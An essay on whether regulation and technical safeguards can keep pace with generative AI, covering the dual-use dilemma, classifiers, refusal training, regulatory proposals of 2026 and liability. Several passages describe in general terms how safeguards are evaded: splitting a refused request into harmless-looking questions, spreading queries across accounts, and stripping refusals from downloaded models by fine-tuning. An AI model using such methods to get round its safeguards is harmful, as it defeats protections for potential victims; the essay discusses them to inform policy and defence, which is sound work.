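# Whether rules and safeguards can keep pace with generative AI

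## What guardrails on generative AI are, and why they may fall behind

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. A guardrail is any limit meant to stop harmful use of such a system. Some guardrails are legal rules set by a legislature or regulator, and others are technical safeguards that developers build into a model or around it. Both may fall behind, because developers release more capable models faster than legislatures write laws, and because people keep finding harmful uses that rule-makers did not foresee.

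### One model, many uses

Developers build a generative model by training it on examples, whereas they write ordinary software as a list of instructions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped prepare, divides the process into stages. During pre-training, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another) when the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which can add or remove behaviour. To make a product, they then connect the model to a chat window, web search, filters and other parts.

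Developers don't program a generative AI model's abilities one at a time, so nobody has a complete list of them. The same model can draft a letter, explain a medical study and repair a spreadsheet formula. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that tests before release cannot reveal every way it may fail in use. The problem is probably worst for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because nobody has experience with anything like them.

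Users then extend the model. They can give it a web browser, memory and control of a computer, which turns it into an agent that plans and carries out a task in many steps. They can also fine-tune it on their own data, or paste in documents that weren't in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that knowledge added by fine-tuning or during use can defeat a developer's effort to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

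Someone might give a model the code of a program that hospitals use to schedule patients and ask where an outsider could break in. The person who maintains the program needs the answer to fix it, but a criminal who wants to lock the hospitals out of their own records needs the same answer. The two requests may match word for word, and so may the replies. AI systems were already quite capable of finding such flaws by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

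This is the dual-use dilemma. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains that if a safeguard looks only at the content of a request, it will turn away some defenders and let some attackers through, wherever its designers draw the line. Context is of limited help because it usually comes from the user, and anyone can claim to maintain the program. An attacker can also split the task into mundane questions, asking what one function does, then what happens if its input is too long, then which other parts of the program rely on its result, until the answers add up to the one the model would have refused to give. Blocking all such questions would make the model of little use to programmers. Limits on harmful cyber uses can also slow defenders' work on tools that find vulnerabilities before attackers do, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines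 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out.

### Statutes, usage policies and filters

People call statutes, company usage policies and filters "rule-based", and they often switch from one to another when arguing about guardrails.

A statute binds the company. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Such duties don't settle whether a model should answer the question about the hospital program. A usage policy sets out what a company's customers may do with its model. It might allow them to test their own software and forbid them to probe anyone else's. The company can rewrite the policy in an afternoon, whereas a legislature has to pass an amendment to change a statute. A filter is software that applies the policy to each request,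 and it has to work quickly enough not to keep the user waiting. One of these guardrails can fail while another works, as when a statute is out of date or a filter misreads a request under a sound policy.

The simplest filters match keywords or patterns. A filter that blocks the word "exploit" would stop a maintainer who pastes in a bug report containing it, but would miss an attacker who asks where a program fails to check its input properly. Pattern matching is fast and consistent, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that it can miss problems that depend on context.

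Many modern filters are classifiers. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model or detector that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. One way to make one is to ask a language model a yes-or-no question about each text. Another is to train one on examples generated from written rules. For its Constitutional Classifiers, the AI company Anthropic used a "constitution", a set of explicit rules on permitted and restricted content, to generate synthetic examples, and trained classifiers on them. These classifiers still depend on the written rules, but they apply them by judging how similar a text is to the examples, so they may recognise a forbidden request in unfamiliar words. They can also make mistakes that no one can find by rereading the rules.

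A trained classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmful, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. In the running example, each false positive leaves a maintainer with an unrepaired flaw.

### The layers of technical safeguards

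Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, judges none of the available methods wholly reliable. Developers therefore stack several, so that one may catch what another misses. What they can stack depends on how they release the model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, who can change the safeguards after release; users reach it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The main layers, in order from training to use, are these:

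| Safeguard | How it works | Can developers add it after release? | Does it need a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Developers remove material on dangerous subjects before the model learns from it. | No, short of training a new model | No |
| Refusal training | Developers fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests. | Yes, in an updated version | Only to make the update reach every user |
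| Input and output classifiers | A detector judges requests and answers and can block them. | Yes | Yes; anyone who runs the model alone can leave the detector off |
| Account monitoring | The company looks for signs of misuse across a customer's requests and can close the account. | Yes | Yes |
| Access limits | The company decides who may use the model, or certain abilities, for instance after an identity check. | Yes | Yes |

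*Position* (2026), a paper on how a censor could repurpose these controls, compares what it takes to change them. Changing the training data requires retraining the model from scratch, which only well-funded groups with the whole training pipeline can do. Changing the fine-tuning requires the model's weights and moderate to high computing power. Changing the controls that operate during use requires access to the running system and comparatively little else.

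Filtering training data is difficult even for a developer who starts in time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality and the internet's many languages as obstacles, and adds that harmfulness depends on context. For example, a textbook chapter on memory errors teaches readers both how to fix them and how to exploit them. Removing all such material would, in the Frontier Model Forum's view, make the model much worse at legitimate security work, and dangerous abilities could still emerge from combinations of text that seems harmless.

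Refusal training changes what the model does but doesn't remove the underlying ability. The model can still find the flaw in the hospital program, but it has learned to decline when the request looks like an attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, perhaps by rewording the request or setting it in a different context. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Companies use red teams, testers who play the attacker, to find such weaknesses early. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists evaluation before release as a current safeguard practice because the results inform both the conditions of release and the design of the other layers.

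Account monitoring can detect misuse that a filter misses when it checks each message alone. Forty small questions about the same hospital program look suspicious when viewed together, although a patient attacker can avoid detection by spreading them over several accounts.

Access limits depend on who is asking, which the content of a request cannot settle. Wybitul proposes that everyday requests should need no check, while requests involving advanced cybersecurity, bioengineering or chemical synthesis should require an institution to confirm the user's affiliation. The hospital program's maintainer would then get an answer that a stranger would be refused. Wybitul concedes that this raises problems of privacy and unequal access. A volunteer who maintains free software at home, for example, may have no institution to vouch for them.

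A company can also use a staged release, giving a model first to selected users and only later, or with more safeguards, to the public. If defenders are among the selected users, they can repair flaws before the public release. The adaptation buffer is the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious users can get it cheaply.

Most of the safeguards that are easiest to add late depend on hosting. Bengio and colleagues observe that a host can send a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install an update. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a group that researches open-weight models, goes further and finds that refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only where people use a model exclusively through interfaces that its developer monitors. Someone with a downloaded copy can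 leave the classifier off, remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and ask about the hospital program as often as they like.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to Bengio and colleagues, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

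A law can also rely on a feature that later matters less. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, known as a compute threshold. Developers have since found that they can improve performance by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and those calculations are not included in a training threshold. Management-based regulation is meant to avoid this problem by requiring a company to assess and manage its own risks under supervision, without prescribing the measures.

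Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but legislators would still have to know what to legislate about. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line Evgeny Morozov quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

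Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now anyone can list the harms, but change is hard because technologies have come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many.

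Generative AI shows signs of the same entrenchment. Applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after deployment disrupts the services built on it. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, much like Collingridge's, in which acting early risks ineffective or even harmful measures and waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed.

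Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since prediction fails, he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with remedies such as keeping several technical options open. By his standard, a hosted model is easier to correct than an open-weight release, but researchers and small firms lose the freedom to study a hosted model closely, adapt it and run it on their own machines.

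Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can measure how much of that flexibility is worth paying for. He also doubts that people are usually so ignorant of a technology's effects, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Generative AI seems to fall between these two cases. It was easy to predict that a model good at writing code would help people attack software, but much harder to predict how soon, how much, and whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

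GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* frames the task of setting guardrails as reducing misuse without interfering too much with beneficial uses. One question is whether legal rules and technical safeguards can stop the criminal without also turning away the maintainer. Another is whether, if a released model can already find the flaw, later safeguards can contain that ability.

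## The case for binding rules that are kept up to date

Supporters of binding rules accept that technology changes faster than statutes, but they think legislators can close much of the gap. A statute can forbid a harm without naming a technique, leave the technical details to an agency that revises them, and give companies clear duties they can plan for. Supporters also think such rules are necessary because competing companies won't keep costly promises for long.

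### Harms instead of techniques

In *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, Barrington (2025) argues that the harms of generative AI are old ones. Barrington, a doctoral student at Berkeley who specialises in deepfakes, published the essay on the policy site Tech Policy Press. She writes that people committed fraud, harassed each other and spread false information to millions before these models existed, and that the scale and speed have changed. She would apply nuclear standards to AI in the nuclear industry and pharmaceutical rules to AI in drug discovery, rather than regulate AI as a single thing. On this view, legislators don't have to predict the next model, because they already know which harms they want to prevent.

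One of her examples is the action that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, took in 2024 against robocalls (automated calls that play a message) with AI-generated voices. The FCC acted under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Bagg, Fowler and Kim (2024) explain in *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls* that the law forbids calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, unless an exemption applies.

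In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covered AI voices. In late January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to stay home from the state's primary. A week later the FCC's chairwoman proposed applying the 1991 law to AI voices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). On 8 February the commission unanimously agreed to apply it, with immediate effect and without needing a new law from Congress.

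*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, points out that robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls. A clinic can still use a synthetic voice to remind patients of appointments if they have agreed to such calls. Barrington therefore overstates the rule by calling it a ban, as did the FCC (2024) when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. The rule is arguably a better example for Barrington than a ban would be, since it restricts the abuse and leaves the tool available.

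It is also an easy case, because the 1991 law already contained the word "artificial" and the new calls were much like the old ones. The ruling gave state attorneys general new grounds to pursue callers, but they still have to find the callers.

A law against a harm also tends to be enforced only after the harm is done. A law against breaking into hospital computers applies whether the intruder found the flaw by hand or with a model, but by the time prosecutors use it, the hospital has lost its records. Prosecution may be a tolerable response to nuisance calls, but it is a poor way to deal with a biological weapon. To prevent the worst harms, legislators have to put duties on developers before release. Someone then has to decide which models to test, what to test them for, and how to do it, and those details go out of date.

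### Fixed duties and changeable details

The usual answer is for the legislature to set the duty and the penalties, and for an agency to keep the details current. A duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons could stay in force for decades while the agency replaces the test every year.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, mainly for the US federal government, follows this design. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic expects that the list of risks will also need to change. It also concedes that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power, and that a threshold based on what models can do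 might then work better than one based on calculations.

Supporters in Congress emphasise certainty. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would place duties on the largest developers. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, the Democrat Scott Peters praises its "clear, uniform" standards as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty state laws. Specific rules do offer more certainty than broad standards. A company can easily plan for a duty to report a serious incident within 15 days, as Anthropic proposes, but it may not learn what a duty to act reasonably requires until a court rules.

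But a rule that an agency reviews every year is harder to plan around than one that stays the same. An agency could reduce this uncertainty by changing only the tests and thresholds, on a published timetable, and leaving the duties alone. Some uncertainty would remain, because the test largely determines what a developer must do to meet the duty.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for market share and investors' money will produce the worst outcomes unless regulation changes what the market rewards. Voluntary commitments are easier for companies to update than binding rules, but a developer that delays a release to finish its safety tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. A law requiring both to test would remove that advantage.

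Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about voluntary action. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract the best recruits and rivals copy them to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He still wants legislation, so he evidently doesn't expect recruitment to be enough.

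### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei set out his case for binding rules in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His company, Anthropic, has a large commercial interest in the outcome. The rules would bind Anthropic and its closest rivals, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public.

Much of the essay explains why Anthropic had earlier asked for less. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company already thought AI might help someone make biological weapons, or might itself act in ways that threatened humanity, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the real dangers.

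He says the same thing has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Since a statute is harder to revise than a company's policy, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

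Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. At that stage it wanted "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could adapt as good practice emerged. The idea was to collect evidence, then use it to write narrower, stricter laws. This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, provided the later laws are passed in time.

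By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed that frontier models could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. Biological risks might soon follow, he writes, and perhaps risks from models acting on their own. He now wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold in four areas:

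- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three

If the assessment showed unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or deter the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, these ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

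Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He proposes regulating them much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Outside experts would test an AI model before the public used it, and the government could withdraw it later if it proved dangerous.

The comparison works for the principle of outside testing but is weak in other respects. Aircraft certification mostly checks whether a plane will fail in normal use, while airport security deals with hijackers. An AI tester has to consider what a determined criminal could do with a model that works perfectly. Regulators can also ground a fleet, but they can't recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

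Regulation can also be too slow, as Amodei's own essay shows. He complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, partly because they assume that drugs often don't work and often aren't safe. He predicts that AI-designed drugs will "jam or overload" this system. Yet drug regulation is one of his three models for regulating AI. He explains that he worries more about missing a danger with AI itself and more about delay with its products. That is reasonable, but an AI agency could easily become as slow as a drug agency, since people blame regulators for disasters more readily than for delays.

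### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei himself raises one of the main objections. Critics in the tradition of the economist Friedrich Hayek argue that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules are burdensome and don't work.

Supporters reply that regulators can get the information. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, question its staff and then publish their own assessment. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter in the House describes work to secure more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that the federal government has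 the expertise to keep pace.

Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", so a law that took effect soon would depend on a small supply of qualified evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms as a healthy market for them develops, while always keeping the authority to step in. Starting with the government seems safer, though it would have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

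These replies work fairly well for known dangers but less well for unknown ones. An evaluator with full access can find out whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack. But Anthropic had complete access to its own models and, by Amodei's account, still wrote lists that missed major risks. An outside agency is unlikely to do better. Annual review would limit how long a bad list lasts. Until the next review, a new kind of fraud or fake image would fall outside all four areas, and the authorities would have to rely on broadly worded older laws like the one the FCC used.

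### Whether large companies write the rules

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks compares this to the DMV, the state office that licenses American drivers. He predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which he says won't adopt the same constraints.

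Amodei replied on X in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic has argued for testing frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, agrees with him. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he grants that big chains probably comply more easily than small ones. He adds that some of China's AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

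The exemptions are a good answer to the objection that such rules would crush start-ups. But if dangerous models become cheap to train, a company small enough to be exempt could build one.

A large company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and exemptions for small firms do not prevent that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Lobbying may explain this, but legislators may also prefer measures that companies have already shown to be workable.

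Anthropic's own draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October 2026, is more direct evidence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to bring its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the evaluators stayed independent.

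Other drafts would give the government a stronger hand:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | The judge decides before any block |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Not specified in the bill's summary |
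| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | The government | A company can challenge the block |

Under the Senate draft, a company would have to go to court to lift a block, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win in court before it could impose one. That order matters a great deal when a release is days away. The summary of the FRONTIER Act comes from BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The Senate terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

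Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that business interests had won out over safety. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. The framework did list court enforcement as one option for preventing overreach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

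Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for considerably more. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the principles he published on 30 November, alongside proposals to slow development, would let the government block a model's training as well as its release. But an essay is easier to write than a bill, so the October draft is better evidence of what the company will settle for. Critics forced a revision of that draft only because someone leaked it. The objection is therefore strong against rules that companies draft in private but weaker against binding rules in general, since the House and Senate proposals show that legislators can write stronger ones.

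Congress has not yet passed binding rules for AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would probably still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

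## The case against fixed rules: flexible supervision or general law

Amodei wants a statute despite his complaints about fixed lists of requirements. Other people who share those complaints would largely do without detailed rules. Some want companies to manage their own risks under a regulator's supervision. Others would rely on general law, such as fraud, consumer protection and liability for damage, and otherwise leave developers free to experiment.

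Both groups think that detailed rules written in advance will fit poorly with a technology that has so many uses. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), a law-and-economics analysis of the EU's AI Act written during the final negotiations, argues that the EU was applying long-established product-safety principles to a technology too versatile for them. A standard can define a safe toaster because a toaster has one use, but no standard can list everything people do with a language model.

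### Supervising how companies manage risk

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a detailed case for flexible supervision in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They use "guardrail" more narrowly than usual, to mean a fixed rule that prescribes or forbids a design, or sets a level of performance it must reach. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable. Under such a ban, a model can still discriminate by learning from postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from finding and correcting the bias.

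Their alternative is management-based regulation, which mostly leaves the choice of measures to the company. Regulators already use this approach for food safety, toxic pollution and the security of chemical plants, because the plants differ too much for one set of instructions. An AI company would have to:

- write down what its system is for, how people use it, and how it could fail or cause harm
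- adopt procedures to reduce those risks, which might include red teaming during training
- monitor the system after release and collect reports of harm
- revise the plan as it learns more, and record the changes

The regulator's main job is to check the process. It could read the company's risk documents and information about its training data, or have outside auditors do so. For riskier systems, it could insist on approving the plan and reviewing it periodically. Coglianese and Crum would set stricter requirements for general-purpose models, because people can use them in more harmful ways, and for designs that have already failed, such as one known to leak sensitive information. To judge roughly whether a use of AI needs supervision at all, they ask whether a human doing the same task would need it.

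In the hospital scheduling example, a developer under this regime would have to anticipate that customers will ask for flaws in software they don't own. It would have to decide how to separate maintainers from intruders, measure how often it gets this wrong, and respond when attackers get around its safeguards. It might use identity checks, account monitoring or a method nobody has invented yet. If a new misuse appeared next month, the duty would already cover it without new legislation.

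Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of outside review with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark street. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. They suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, which is plausible, though the need for it is easier to see in hindsight.

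They would accept fixed rules where both the danger and the remedy are obvious, such as a law requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

### Whether a regulator can check the plan

The argument for letting companies choose their safeguards is that they know much more about their models than any regulator does. But that also makes it hard for a regulator to tell a good plan from a cheap one. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can rate the risk as low, and an inspector may have no basis for disagreeing.

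Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that companies may only "go through the motions" when they produce plans. They propose continuing oversight, with audits by the regulator or third parties who have enough information about how the company trained and runs its system. Flexible supervision therefore needs the same scarce experts as Amodei's testing regime, and perhaps better ones, since an auditor has to judge a company's reasoning as well as its test results.

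Some evidence suggests that the approach works in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite one study that found less toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan for its prevention, and another that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US government required food safety plans. Those problems were easier, partly because officials can count illnesses and so learn whether the plans work, even if they can't judge any one plan. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented. Attackers, unlike bacteria, can also look for gaps in a safety plan. Chemical plant security is a closer comparison because it deals with deliberate attackers, but the paper cites no results from it.

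Some opponents of fixed rules doubt this approach too. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that risk-management regulation can't prevent harm from "outcomes that cannot be known" (quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*). A company can't plan for a misuse that nobody has imagined. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while people learn about new applications, and she prefers rules written for particular uses. Supervisors can reply that monitoring after release will catch many surprises while they are still small. That argument is reasonable for a new kind of scam, but much weaker for a first attack that kills thousands of people.

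The regulator could better address the problem of self-judgement by testing results as well as reading plans. It could hire its own red team, without warning the company, to see whether the model still helps with an attack that the plan was supposed to prevent. A failure would expose a bad plan even if the regulator didn't know how to write a good one. Coglianese and Crum doubt that performance tests can cover a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible harmful outputs. But a regulator wouldn't need to cover them all, because a few surprise tests of the worst uses would make it risky for a company to file an empty plan.

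### The EU's act and American state laws

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, compare how the EU and the United States regulate AI. They find that the EU tried to anticipate AI's risks and control them with one comprehensive set of rules, which made the rules hard to adapt later. American legislatures have tended to act when a specific risk was clear, or in one sector at a time. They judge the American approach more stringent in practice because authorities can enforce it more easily.

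The EU negotiated its rules for years, and University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the result a "rigidity trap". Trein says that adjusting the rules in response to evidence has already proved harder than repealing parts of them, and the EU began to retreat from parts of the act before it fully applied. Adjustment is likely harder in part because each provision belongs to a bargain, so a government that reopens one invites the others to reopen theirs.

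The American rules he and his co-authors have in mind are mostly state laws on matters such as deepfakes, election integrity and content labelling. One state can try a rule, which limits the damage if the rule is bad, and other states can copy it if it works.

The university's summary calls these American rules "leashes", meaning concrete rules that authorities can enforce when they need to. Confusingly, Coglianese and Crum use the same word for a duty to manage risk that leaves the measures open. They also count much of the EU's act as support for their approach, since it requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. The act also bans some uses outright, such as social scoring by governments.

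The EU's difficulties are weak evidence against detailed rules as such, because the act contains both fixed prohibitions and flexible duties, and all of it is hard to amend. Harcourt and colleagues show more convincingly that it is dangerous to put everything into one large statute. Several small laws, even strict ones, may be easier to correct.

Their contrast may also be fading. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that three states' laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and that together they are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's act. Colorado went the other way and repealed its landmark law against "algorithmic discrimination" (AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring people), evidently because there too repealing the law was easier than fixing it.

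### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would give developers more freedom than Coglianese and Crum would. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their inventions are safe.

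Thierer's argument, like the Collingridge dilemma, starts from the fact that people don't know how a technology will be used in the future. If regulators base policy on the worst cases they can imagine, they will also prevent good uses that nobody has imagined. These losses are easy to overlook, because patients can't complain about a treatment that nobody developed. Thierer thinks people learn to live with new technologies mainly through trial and error, and that precaution prevents them from learning this way. He often points to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration left online commerce mostly to private initiative and American companies came to dominate it.

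*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, with rare exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

Under Thierer's approach, existing law would still apply to AI. Telephone fraud remains a crime when the voice is synthetic. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair and deceptive business practices, courts can award damages for defective products, and safety agencies can recall dangerous ones. Broadly worded laws often still apply as technology changes, as the FCC found when it applied a 1991 law to AI voices. Schrepel (2026), in *adaptive regulation*, notes that law's flexible language lets it outlast changes in technology, so that one might even think special adaptive rules are unnecessary.

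Thierer also accepts some precaution where a technology threatens immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. A model that could help someone start a pandemic arguably meets that description, so he and Amodei disagree less than their slogans suggest. They would still disagree about who has to prove the danger, which matters when a model is ready for release and the evidence is incomplete.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) replies that waiting for AI's problems to become clear is like letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Waiting is itself a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. The essay recalls that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. That story supports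 Thierer at least as much as his critics, because the authorities did think about safety early but worried about the wrong thing.

### Where liability fails

Liability has some effect before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The company can choose the cheapest effective safeguard without asking permission. But this only works if victims can find the responsible party, prove that this party caused the harm and collect the money.

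Suppose an intruder uses a model to lock the hospital out of its records. He may live abroad, work under a false name and have run a downloaded model on his own computer, so the hospital may be unable to identify him and sue. It might sue the developer instead, but a court could decide that the intruder's crime caused the loss. The developer would also argue that the answer the model gave the intruder would have helped the program's maintainer. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, no AI company could pay for the damage.

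The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has the advantage when private parties know more about a risk than a regulator does, while regulation has the advantage when those parties couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or could escape being sued. With generative AI, developers know more than regulators, but some users can disappear and some harms could exceed any company's wealth. General law therefore seems a reasonable choice for ordinary disputes between identifiable parties, such as a customer and a company whose chatbot misled him, but it is a poor main defence against anonymous criminals or catastrophes.

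Legislators could strengthen liability by making the developer's responsibility explicit. Stan reports that a September 2026 draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants developers to be liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Lawmakers could also require insurance, which would guarantee some compensation and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards.

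Thierer's supporters would point out that under stricter liability, a developer that must pay for its customers' crimes will refuse more requests, including those from maintainers. A duty of care, like any broad standard, also creates uncertainty. Van Hollen's plan combines liability with mandatory independent evaluation.

### The effort to override state AI laws

In the United States, this argument has become tied to a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Supporters of federal preemption, under which national law displaces state law, say that developers can't experiment freely if they must satisfy fifty legislatures, and that one strict state could in effect regulate the whole country. Thierer proposed a version in 2024, a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules.

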